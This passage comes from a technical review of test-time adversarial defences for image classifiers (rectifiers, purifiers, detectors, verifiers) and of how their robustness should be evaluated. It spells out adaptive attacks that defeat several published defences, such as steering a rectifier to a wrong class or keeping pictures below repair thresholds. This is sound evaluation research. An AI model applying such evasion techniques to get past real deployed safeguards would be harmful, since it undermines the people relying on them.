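The first five defences start from a robust base classifier, and none improves on it. The other four start from a weak one and do improve on it, but only ADP does so by more than six points.

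The attacks on the slowest defences involved compromises. Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter the whole batch when they tested the contrastive repair, and they used batches of 50 pictures instead of 512, which may have weakened the repair. When they hid the comparison pictures from the attacker, the repair still gave no gain on adversarial pictures made by attacking the base classifier.

AID-purifier looked better on SVHN at a budget of 12/255, where the defended system scored 29.1 per cent and the base classifier only 10.5. A longer attack with ten restarts reduced the defended system's score to 25.0, so the true figure may be lower still.

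### Recovering the label by re-attacking the input

Morimoto and colleagues also optimise the picture at test time, but only to find which label comes next. The simplest version of their rectifier computes one gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in its current label, moves the picture along the sign of that gradient in up to 1,000 small steps, and returns the first new label. Another version recomputes the gradient as it goes, and a third uses DeepFool to move the picture towards the nearest estimated boundary. All three recovered labels about equally well.

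The extra push is usually tiny. On CIFAR-10, C&W moved the pictures by an average Euclidean distance of 0.157, and the rectifier needed to move them only 0.0028 more. LocalSearch was the hardest attack for the rectifier on that dataset. It makes large changes to a few pixels and leaves the picture further from the boundary, but the rectifier still recovered the true label for about 91 per cent of those pictures.

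Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the method does much worse when a picture lies far inside the wrong class. They tested this with attacks that targeted the classes the classifier had ranked second to fifth. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, the rectifier recovered about 96 per cent of the labels when the target was the second-ranked class, 27 per cent when it was the third and 12 per cent when it was the fifth. On the other two datasets, it recovered between 14 and 17 per cent for the fifth-ranked class. Some of these pictures were separated from the true class by a third class.

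Those FGSM pictures had very large perturbations. For the fifth-ranked class, the average Euclidean distance was 9.18, or about 42/255 per value if spread evenly over 3,072 values on a 0-to-1 scale. An iterative attack on the same class needed only 0.444. The rectifier recovered the true label for about 85 per cent of the iterative attack's pictures, but that attack used only about a quarter of the distance that a budget of 8/255 allows and was not designed to defeat the rectifier.

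None of the attacks in the paper targets the rectified label. An adaptive attacker would go after the assumption that the nearest other class is the true one. Let $j$ be the wrong label that the base classifier now gives. The DeepFool version estimates the distance to each other class $k$ as

$$d_k = \frac{z_j - z_k}{\|\nabla z_j - \nabla z_k\|_2}$$

and heads for the smallest. The attacker therefore needs a third class that is closer than the true class $y$. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 7 for dog and 6 for lorry, and the gradient differences all have length 10. The distance is 0.3 to cat and 0.1 to lorry, so the rectifier returns "lorry".

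The attacker can aim for this without differentiating through the re-attack, using the second-highest wrong logit minus the true logit as the loss. This loss is positive when two wrong classes outrank the true one. It is only a guide, because the lengths of the gradient differences vary. The attacker should therefore run the real rectifier on intermediate images and keep any that it mislabels.

An even easier attack may be possible. The rectifier always changes the label, so it needs a detector to keep clean pictures away from it. Morimoto and colleagues paired it with A²D, which flags a picture if a small re-attack can change its label. An attacker could move a picture almost to the decision boundary and stop while the base classifier still labels it correctly. A²D would probably flag the picture, and the rectifier would then push it over the boundary to a wrong label. False alarms on clean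 pictures already cause this error. With one CIFAR-10 setting of the detector, the combined system labelled 88.7 per cent of attacked pictures correctly but only 86.6 per cent of clean ones.

### An attack that helps the repair to notice it

REAL, the method in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025), uses the abnormally high confidence that many attacks produce. It measures confidence by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. REAL first changes the picture to raise the entropy, which makes the classifier less confident in the wrong label, and then lowers the entropy so that the classifier becomes confident in one class. Both phases also lower an auxiliary loss, such as SOAP's measure of disagreement between altered copies of the picture.

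REAL skips the repair if the entropy and the auxiliary loss are both below thresholds, which it sets from the averages on clean pictures. Otherwise it runs up to five rounds of repair. It stops early if both measures fall below their thresholds, or if the label has changed and the auxiliary loss is below its threshold.

The defence-aware attack maximises

$$L_{\text{cls}} - L_{\text{aux}} + \sigma L_{\text{ent}}$$

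where the terms are the classification loss, the auxiliary loss and the entropy. As $\sigma$ rose, the attack grew stronger at first and then weaker. Ma and colleagues conclude that the need for a well-chosen $\sigma$ makes the defence hard to exploit, but an attacker can simply try many values, as in any weight sweep.

The published loss measures the attacked picture before the repair and includes neither the thresholds nor the stopping rules. Its entropy term may work against the attacker, because high entropy triggers the repair. If a picture is confidently mislabelled and has a low auxiliary loss, it passes both thresholds and the system returns the wrong label without attempting a repair. The obvious adaptive attack is therefore to keep the entropy low and reduce the auxiliary loss until the system skips the repair. This attack is possible only where REAL uses the thresholds, which it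 does with the label-consistency loss on CIFAR-10 but not with the reconstruction loss.

Ma and colleagues also ran the BPDA attack that had broken SOAP, with 1,000 iterations and gradients averaged over the intermediate pictures. Adding REAL to SOAP raised accuracy against this attack from 3.6 to 18.7 per cent with one classifier and from 11.3 to 20.5 per cent with a larger one. The attack did target the repaired picture, but an approximate gradient cannot capture how the thresholds and stopping rules respond to the attacker's changes.

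The undefended classifiers' accuracy also casts doubt on this result. They scored 4.0 and 17.2 per cent in this test, although the same paper reports about zero for undefended networks of the same types under ordinary PGD. Unless the adversarial images were generated against the repaired system, the attack was too weak even against classifiers with no defence. The explanation given for REAL's advantage is that its changing objectives make the gradient direction harder to find, which describes an obstacle to this attack more than a robust classifier.

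In a further test, REAL combined with ADP had a reported accuracy of at least 92 per cent under every attack. The same table lists 86.14 per cent for ADP alone under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues had already found 33.7 per cent for ADP with the same classifier architecture. The attacks in that table probably did not go through the purifier.

### AMRM-Pure and the gradients of diffusion models

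*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repairs a picture with a network that hides some patches and predicts them from the rest. Small adversarial changes make these predictions much worse, so the method adjusts the picture step by step to lower the reconstruction loss. One version uses a masked autoencoder (MAE), and the other uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time). Each version also has a fine-tuned form that uses the classification loss.

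The main attack took 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step and computed gradients through the whole purifier. A separate test used BPDA with EOT. The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and includes DiffPure, an earlier defence that adds noise to a picture and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA and EOT (%) | Accuracy under full gradients and EOT (%) |
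|---|---|---|
| AMRM-Pure, MAE | 78.89 | 40.53 |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 83.44 | 50.57 |
| Fine-tuned, MAE | 80.17 | 45.15 |
| Fine-tuned, MaskDiT | 85.41 | 62.13 |
| DiffPure (larger classifier in the second test) | 78.53 | 42.20 |

Testing only with BPDA would have overstated the accuracy of the four AMRM-Pure models by 23 to 38 percentage points. The MEFA study found a gap of similar size for a purifier of this kind. Search attacks would have been even more misleading. The basic MaskDiT version kept 90.96 per cent accuracy under Square Attack and 93.39 per cent under RayS, the second of which is higher than its clean accuracy of 92.03 per cent. An attacker can always submit the clean picture, so accuracy above the clean figure means that the search found almost no successful perturbations and that the excess is due to chance.

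Even the full-gradient figures may be too high. The published repair rule moves by the sign of the reconstruction gradient, so the exact derivative of each unclipped step is the identity. An attack that replaces the sign with a smooth approximation might do better.

These attacks are also slow. Dou and colleagues report that DiffPure takes 12.39 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 32 pictures. If that is the time for one batch, 200 steps with 20 draws would take almost 14 hours per batch on one graphics card, not counting backward passes. The 512 pictures in their test would take about nine days, and the basic MaskDiT version is more than twice as slow. This is why evaluators use few pictures, few draws or gradients that are faster to compute, and the last two make the defence look stronger.

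The paper also describes an attack designed for AMRM-Pure, which minimises

$$(1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{rec}}(x') - \alpha\, L_{\text{cls}}(x')$$

The attacker looks for a picture that the classifier mislabels but the network reconstructs well, presumably so that the purifier will leave it unchanged. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the MaskDiT versions kept 87.24 per cent accuracy without fine-tuning and 88.27 per cent with it. Dou and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict, which makes this attack weaker than the full-gradient one.

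A simpler possible explanation is that the formula applies the classification loss to the attacked picture $x'$ instead of the repaired one, so no term measures the final label. The attacker also doesn't need a low reconstruction loss if the repaired picture gets a wrong label. A fairer joint test would keep the full-gradient loss on the repaired picture and add the reconstruction term with a small weight. If the evaluator also tried a weight of zero, this attack would be at least as strong as the existing full-gradient attack.

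Whether AMRM-Pure beats adversarial training also depends on the attack. Dou and colleagues compared the two using AutoAttack, although they note elsewhere that it tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences. Under AutoAttack, their best CIFAR-10 model scores 75.83 per cent, and the best adversarially trained model in the comparison, which used a million extra training images, scores 63.35. Under the 200-step attack with random draws, their model scores 62.13. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, AMRM-Pure also leads under AutoAttack but trails by about six points under the 200-step attack.

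## Can a better second stage make up for a weak base classifier?

On CIFAR-10, none of the test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested clearly improved a robust base classifier, and only one added much to a weak one. Other designs might do better, but any second stage has limits. The clearest limit applies to a second stage that receives only the logits. If an attacker can give a picture of a cat the same logits as a genuine picture of a dog, no such second stage can label both correctly.

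### Two pictures with the same logits

Suppose $x_A$ is a picture of class A and $x_B$ is an untouched picture of class B. The attacker finds a picture $x'_A$, within the budget around $x_A$, whose logits equal those of $x_B$. A deterministic second stage that receives only logits then gives

$$G(x'_A) = g(z(x'_A)) = g(z(x_B)) = G(x_B)$$

If the shared label is B, the attack has succeeded, and if it is anything else, the system mislabels an untouched picture. A larger or better-trained $g$ doesn't help, because the two pictures now have the same logits. A random $g$ doesn't help much either, because it draws both labels from the same distribution, so at least one of the two pictures gets its true label no more than half the time.

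The attacker can try to perturb a test picture so that its logits match those of a picture from another class that the system labels correctly. If such a match exists for every test picture, robust accuracy is zero. On CIFAR-10 the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to match ten logits, although the perturbation budget may still rule out an exact match.

A near-match is enough if the second stage changes smoothly. Let $s_i$ be its score for class $i$, and suppose that

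$$|s_i(z) - s_i(z')| \le L\, \|z - z'\|$$

for every class and every pair of logit vectors. Let $m$ be the lead of class B over the next class on $x_B$. A mismatch of size $\delta$ lowers B's score by at most $L\delta$ and raises any other score by at most $L\delta$, so B stays ahead whenever

$$\delta < \frac{m}{2L}$$

With a lead of 6 and $L = 2$, any mismatch below 1.5 is close enough. For the two-layer logit corrector, $L$ is at most the product of the largest singular values of $W_1$ and $W_2$. A second stage with hard thresholds has no finite $L$, and a near-match could fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Even so, logit matching defeated the noise-based corrector in practice, and the detector in *Are Odds Really Odd?* still failed after 25 rounds of retraining.

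The argument does not apply if the second stage also receives the picture, because $x'_A$ and $x_B$ have different pixels. But $g$ must then use those pixels to tell an altered cat from a real dog, which is the robust classification problem that the base classifier failed to solve. At the extreme, $g$ ignores the logits and is a second, more robust classifier.

It also fails if the base classifier's logits are hard to match. Adversarial training limits how far a small change to the picture can move them, so it may be impossible to give a picture of a cat the logits of a genuine picture of a dog this way. An evaluator can check this by running logit matching and comparing the smallest mismatch with $m/2L$.

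Even then, two attacked pictures can have the same logits, $z(x'_A) = z(x'_B)$, where $x'_B$ is an altered version of $x_B$. A second stage that receives only these logits must mislabel one of the pictures. A detector's task is easier because it can reject both.

### From detection to classification

The option to reject is worth roughly a factor of two in the perturbation budget, according to Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Let $F$ be a classifier that may also reject its input. It is robust on a picture $x$ with label $y$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and, for every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either returns $y$ or rejects. Tramèr uses $F$ to build a classifier $S$ that never rejects. Given an input $u$, $S$ works as follows:

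1. Run $F$ on $u$. If $F$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $F$ rejects $u$, search all the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $u$ for one that $F$ accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

Whenever $F$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, $S$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. To prove this, take any $u$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If $F$ accepts $u$, its label must be $y$, because $u$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $F$ rejects $u$, the search will find an accepted picture, since $x$ itself is within range and $F$ accepts it. The search may find some other picture $v$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

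$$d(x, v) \le d(x, u) + d(u, v) \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $F$ must label $v$ as $y$ too. In both cases $S$ returns $y$.

For example, if $\epsilon$ is eight colour steps and a pixel value starts at 100, an attacker with half that budget can raise it to 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, all within eight steps of the original.

The search makes $S$ too slow to use. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by up to four steps in either direction, so it has up to nine options, which gives about $10^{2931}$ pictures to check. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it might miss the accepted picture.

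Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a picture within $\epsilon/2$ to which the classifier gives a different label. Suppose the detector accepts an attacked picture $u$ at distance up to $\epsilon$ from $x$. The midpoint between $u$ and $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so it has the same label as $u$ and also the true label $y$, which means the label of $u$ is correct. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any clean picture whose label an attacker could change within $\epsilon/2$.

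Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39 per cent certified accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a detector with 37 per cent at 8/255.

### What a large claim implies

The reduction lets an evaluator compare a detector's reported robustness with results for robust classifiers, which have been tested much more thoroughly. If a detector has 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, then there is a slow classifier, trained on the same data, with at least 90 per cent at 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy was 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 per cent at 1.45. The best existing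 classifier scored 30 per cent at that distance.

Either such a detector is an unannounced breakthrough in classification or its evaluation is wrong. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely, partly because most of the 14 detectors were tested only against fixed attacks. However, a false claim can also pass the check. Logit matching had already broken the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues, yet it was one of the two that passed, with an implied robust accuracy of 66 per cent at 4/255, compared with 79 per cent for the best classifier.

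The check would be less convincing if slow computation could itself make a classifier robust. Tramèr doubts that it can, because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but robust accuracy is lower on new images.

Later theory complicates this view. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that detecting attacks and giving correct outputs despite them are equivalent for classification under their definitions, but not for generative tasks. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a retitled revision from October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that a defence that computes more after receiving the input can be strictly stronger than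 any fixed model. That proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and supports a result about generative tasks, so it is weak evidence that image classifiers would be more robust if they computed more.

A defence that recovers labels is already a classifier, because it returns a label for every picture, so its accuracy at 8/255 should be compared with that of adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255 without any reduction. The combined detector and rectifier from Morimoto and colleagues labelled 88.7 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but the attacks were oblivious, and some made far smaller changes than 8/255 allows. The best model in Bunzel's survey scored 75.28 per cent at 8/255. If the defence had also reached 88.7 per cent against adaptive attacks at that budget, re-attacking the input would have beaten years of work on adversarial training.

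### Training the second stage on adaptive attacks

The best argument for a strong second stage is that adversarial training works for classifiers and might also work for the second stage. The base classifier could then stay unchanged and keep its clean accuracy.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, tried this with a method called RADAR. They left an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a separate detector network on pictures from the orthogonal attack, which targeted both networks. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with the detector set to flag 5 per cent of clean pictures, the attack's average success rate fell from 84 to 1 per cent. The average for the selective attack, which the detector had not trained on, fell from 85 to 2 per cent.

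Tramèr's check suggests these figures are too good. With the VGG-13 network, the classifier mislabelled 5.79 per cent of clean pictures, the detector flagged another 5 per cent, and the attack's success rate rounded to zero. Even if none of these errors overlap, robust accuracy with rejection is about 89 per cent at 16/255. That implies a slow classifier with about 89 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, almost 14 points above the best model in Bunzel's survey.

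The attacks also grew weaker as the budget increased. Success rates reached 17 per cent at some smaller budgets but were at most 6 per cent at 16/255. The true success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still submit the smaller perturbation. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss levelled off after a few steps at a much higher value than before. They took this as evidence of resilience, but a stuck optimiser would produce the same curve.

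A more recent test gives a less flattering and more believable result. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, kept an undefended ResNet-18 as the base classifier and trained a copy of it as a "verifier". For each training picture with label $y$, they chose a wrong class $r$ and ran seven PGD steps at 8/255 to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(u), r) - \mathrm{CE}(g(u), y) + 0.05\, P(u, r)$$

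Here $u$ is the altered picture, $f$ is the base classifier and $g$ is the verifier. The first term pushes the base classifier towards $r$, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true label. $P$ is a penalty that is small when the base classifier's internal activations resemble those of genuine pictures of $r$. The verifier then trained to give the original label to both the clean and the altered picture, and a further term kept its outputs on clean pictures close to the base classifier's. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier gives too little probability to the base classifier's label.

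On CIFAR-10, about 57 per cent of successful targeted attacks at 8/255 escaped the verifier, whether the attacker used PGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, or AutoAttack followed by PGD steps against both networks. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, let through at least 98 per cent. In a separate ablation, removing the adaptive training raised the verifier's escape rate from 53.8 to 99.8 per cent.

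These attacks aimed at one assigned class per picture, and an attacker who could try all nine wrong classes would probably do better. A Euclidean attack with a limit of 3.0 escaped 95.6 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 37.6 per cent on STL-10, which has larger pictures. Picture size may explain much of this difference. Changing every value by 8/255, the training budget, gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 5.2 on a 96-by-96 STL-10 picture, so a limit of 3.0 is well above that budget on CIFAR-10 but below it on STL-10.

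The verifier did better than the retrained logit detectors, probably because it receives the picture and has a whole network to process it. As is usual with adversarial training, its accuracy on clean pictures was lower, at 85.7 per cent compared with 93.4 per cent for the base classifier on the same pictures. A system that returned the verifier's label would recover labels, but it would amount to an adversarially trained classifier with an unused base classifier beside it.

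### Separating the two stages

An ablation measures what the second stage adds by removing it and attacking again. The gain is

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{RA}(G) - \mathrm{RA}(f)$$

where RA is robust accuracy. Each term needs the strongest attack on that particular system, at the same budget and on the same pictures. If the evaluator makes adversarial examples against $f$ and reuses them on $G$, the base classifier faces an attack designed for it and the defended system does not.

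Croce and colleagues ran both versions for several defences. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent against perturbations of up to 12/255 for SVHN and 8/255 for the rest.

| Second stage | Base classifier | Base alone | Defended, attack made against the base | Defended, strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | First CIFAR-10 model | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Hedge Defense | Second CIFAR-10 model | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
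| Hedge Defense | Third CIFAR-10 model | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| AID-purifier | SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

Under the reused attacks, every base classifier gains from its second stage. Under stronger attacks, Hedge Defense adds almost nothing to any of its three base classifiers, and AID-purifier makes two of its three worse. AID-purifier helps only the SVHN classifier, which was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40 per cent robust accuracy and 86 per cent clean accuracy. Replacing the weak base classifier would therefore have helped more than adding the purifier.

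A system that can reject inputs needs a further control, because some of its apparent robustness comes from rejecting pictures more or less at random. The base classifier should be allowed to reject the same share of pictures, for example the 5 per cent of clean pictures on which it is least confident.

*A Few Large Shifts* reports about 93 per cent robust accuracy for its layer-inconsistency detector with an adversarially trained base classifier, but its main results do not include that classifier alone, so they do not show how much the detector added. Results at different detection thresholds give some indication. When the attack's two terms had equal weight, letting the detector flag 20 per cent of clean pictures instead of 5 raised robust accuracy from 20.72 to 38.23 per cent on the standard base classifier. On the adversarially trained one, it raised robust accuracy only from 93.32 to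 93.43 per cent, so stricter detection caught almost none of the remaining attacks.

The base classifier may therefore account for most of the 93 per cent, but that would be surprising too. The figure counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. On the same basis, the best model in Bunzel's survey still labels about 80 per cent correctly under attack. If the base classifier alone scored close to 93 per cent, the most likely explanation would be that the attack is weak. Running AutoAttack on the base classifier would help to test this.

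Ablation can also test the parts of a second stage. Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the penalty on internal activations, the "signature guidance" that distinguishes their method, and repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10. Without it, the escape rate under PGD fell from 57.2 to 51.1 per cent. The penalty improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made it easier to evade.

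## How should robustness be tested and reported?

Some evaluations have overstated robustness because the attack targeted the wrong label, followed a poor gradient or stopped too early, or because the evaluator miscounted successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with existing techniques, and concluded that evaluators already had the right tools but were using them badly.

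### The order of the attacks

A good test starts with a simple attack on the whole defence and becomes more elaborate only where that attack fails.

1. State the threat model: the dataset, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. The attacker should know both stages in full, including thresholds, stopping rules and any rule that maps outputs to labels. Only random numbers drawn afresh for each run stay secret. Say whether the system may reject a picture and how often an attacker may submit one.
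2. Score only the final label. Put the whole defended system into one function that takes a picture and returns the final scores, and use that function to count every success. Record the base label separately, as a diagnostic.
3. Attack the whole system with the task loss.
4. Attack the base classifier alone and submit every resulting picture to the defended system, including those that did not fool the base classifier.
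5. Attack the second stage alone.
6. Run combined losses over a wide range of weights, including zero and some negative values.
7. On the pictures that survive, try every wrong class as a target, several random restarts and at least one gradient-free attack.
8. Keep the worst result for each picture.

Step 5 is the least familiar. If the second stage takes only logits, the evaluator can treat the logits as free variables and look for a point $z^*$, not far from the clean logits, where $g$ returns a wrong label. This search is cheap because it never runs the base classifier. PGD then tries to reach that point by minimising

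$$\|z(x') - z^*\|_2^2$$

Searching over logits first, then using PGD to minimise the distance to the logits found, can find successes that the task loss misses. In the invented system described earlier, PGD on the task loss could not reach (11, 3, 1) from the clean logits, but it can minimise the distance to that point once the search has found it. There may still be no picture within the perturbation budget that produces those logits, so the evaluator should also try the logits of genuine pictures as targets.

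Step 7 requires the most computation. On CIFAR-10, attacking nine target classes with five restarts of 100 steps each takes 4,500 gradient steps per picture, and averaging each gradient over 20 random draws raises that to 90,000 gradient computations.

### Counting the pictures that survive

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on 100 pictures. The final label is still right for 50 pictures after an attack on the task loss, for 45 after a combined loss and for 60 after a gradient-free search. The attacks succeed on different pictures:

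| Attacks that the picture survives | Pictures |
|---|---|
| All three | 28 |
| Task loss and combined loss only | 5 |
| Task loss and gradient-free only | 12 |
| Combined loss and gradient-free only | 8 |
| Task loss only | 5 |
| Combined loss only | 4 |
| Gradient-free only | 12 |
| None | 26 |

The robust accuracy to report is 28 per cent, the share of pictures that survive all three attacks, because an attacker who knows the defence can run every attack on a private copy and submit whichever picture works. The mean of the three results, 51.7 per cent, is too high because the threat model does not require the attacker to pick an attack at random and never check whether it worked. The best single attack's 45 per cent is also too high, since the attacker does not have to use the same attack on every picture.

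In symbols, with $x_i^a$ for the result of attack $a$ on picture $i$,

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a \mathbf{1}[G(x_i^a) = y_i]$$

The list of attacks should include doing nothing, so that a picture the system already mislabels counts as a failure.

A paper has to publish the combined count, because a reader can't work out the 28 from the three totals. Depending on the overlaps, the same totals could leave anything from 0 to 45 survivors. Even the weakest attack, the gradient-free search, matters, because without it the evaluator would have reported 33 per cent.

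Running the attacks in sequence saves time. If the combined loss goes first, the task loss needs to run on only 45 pictures and the gradient-free search on 33, which makes 178 runs instead of 300. The evaluator should still run the oblivious attack and the main adaptive attack on every picture, because comparing their totals is a useful check.

A hundred pictures also give an imprecise estimate. If 28 survive, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the survival rate under these attacks runs from about 20 to 38 per cent. With 1,000 pictures and the same survival rate, it would extend about three percentage points either side of the estimate. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling the pictures, and a better attack could lower the result by far more.

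### Re-scoring attacks on random defences

Taking the worst result can make a random defence look weaker than it is. Suppose that the system mislabels each candidate picture with probability 0.1, whatever the attacker does. An evaluator who tries 20 candidates and runs the defence once on each will see at least one error with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If every test picture behaves this way, the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 12 per cent. But the chosen candidates succeeded only by chance, and the system would label 90 per cent of them correctly on the next run.

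If a defence is randomised, the evaluator should use separate random draws to choose an adversarial example and to score it. The evaluator can run the defence 50 times on each candidate, choose the one it mislabels most often, and then score that one on several hundred new draws. The robust accuracy is the average share of correct labels on the new draws. Reusing the first 50 would understate it, because the candidate was chosen partly for chance errors on those draws.

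The 88 per cent would be the right figure for an attacker who can submit 20 pictures and needs only one to succeed. With three attempts, the chance is 27 per cent, so the threat model should include the number of submissions allowed.

### Warning signs

If accuracy is higher under the adaptive attack than under the oblivious one, the adaptive attack is faulty. Equal accuracy under both is normal when the second stage rarely changes the base label, as in the anti-adversary defence. But if the second stage corrects many labels and the adaptive attack still does no better than the oblivious one, the adaptive attack is probably not using the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

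Another check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. The attacker could then turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. The attack needs enough steps for this to be a fair test. At a step size of 2/255, a pixel value takes up to 128 steps to cross its full range.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran this check on six published robust classifiers. The unlimited attack failed on between two and five pictures out of ten for five of them, and on all ten for the sixth, which has a detector. When Yao and colleagues used their automated search on the sixth, its accuracy fell from 77.64 per cent under AutoAttack to 26.87 per cent, but the accuracy of another of the six fell only from 59.53 to 59.51 per cent. A failed unlimited attack is therefore a good reason to examine the attack, but it doesn't prove that the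 reported accuracy is wrong.

More steps should raise an attack's success rate until it levels off. If 1,000 steps do no better than 10, the evaluator should plot the loss at each step. A task loss that rises and then levels off suggests that the attack has converged, at least from that starting point. If the loss never rises, the gradient is useless. If it keeps rising while the final label stays correct, the loss is probably inconsistent, as it was when PGD attacked the noise-based corrector.

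According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench flags an evaluation if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks.

### Automatic checks on the attack

Pintor and colleagues turned these signs and others into six checks that a program can run. The first two are run before the attack, and the unlimited attack comes last.

| Check | What triggers it | Repair |
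|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10 per cent or more, on average, over 100 random points very close to the picture | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later picture that is not one | Keep the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1 per cent of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
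| Transfer failure | The picture fools the model used to make it, but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

An oblivious attack on a second-stage defence triggers the transfer check whenever the base label is wrong and the final label is right. Silent success, where an attack finds a picture that works but returns one that doesn't, is a particular danger with these defences because PGD can move past a picture that defeats the second stage. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last picture, whether or not it was adversarial.

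The checks raised at least one warning for each of seven evaluations known to be flawed and none for two known to be sound, one of an undefended network and the other of an adversarially trained network. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 images under the original attack, two versions of AutoAttack's PGD and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Original | AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack's PGD, scaled margin | Repaired |
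|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one of its detectors) | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with distorted outputs | 85 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The results of the two standard attacks differ by as much as 99 points, so running only one could have badly misled an evaluator. In *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the checks detected the effect of the missing gradient normalisation that Tramèr and colleagues had found by reading the code. Deep Neural Rejection adds a class for adversarial examples, and the original attack sometimes got stuck in that class.

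Passing all six checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which find known kinds of bug but can't show that none remain. For instance, the incomplete-optimisation check gave no warning for defensive distillation, because it detects attacks that stop while still making progress, and the attack on this defence never made any.

### Planting an adversarial example

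Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test picture, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one on its boundary.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer that gives the inner points one label and the boundary points another. Skip the picture if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
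3. Run the original attack on this new two-class network. Each boundary point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
4. Try a similar number of random points, to see how easy the problem is.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95 per cent of the pictures. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test, including those on Mixup Inference and the noise-based corrector. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

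One of these two was the training method *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*. The original attack on it found a planted example for only 4 per cent of pictures. The evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. On the real defence, the corrected attack cut accuracy from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

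The other was a detector that examines the network's internal activations. Detectors need two versions of the test: a regular one, in which the planted example must escape the detector, and an inverted one, in which the detector must flag it. The inverted version catches attacks that pass the regular one by ignoring the detector. The original attack on this detector scored 26 and 63 per cent on the two versions. An attack that copied the internal features of a genuine picture scored 99 per cent and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99 to below 12 per cent.

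Both of the original attacks that passed should have failed. In one case, random search alone succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, so the planted problem was too easy. The other attack, on EMPIR, the three-network vote, pushed pictures away from the label the system predicted rather than from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the system's mistakes. The test could not detect this, because its two-class network always labels the clean picture correctly.

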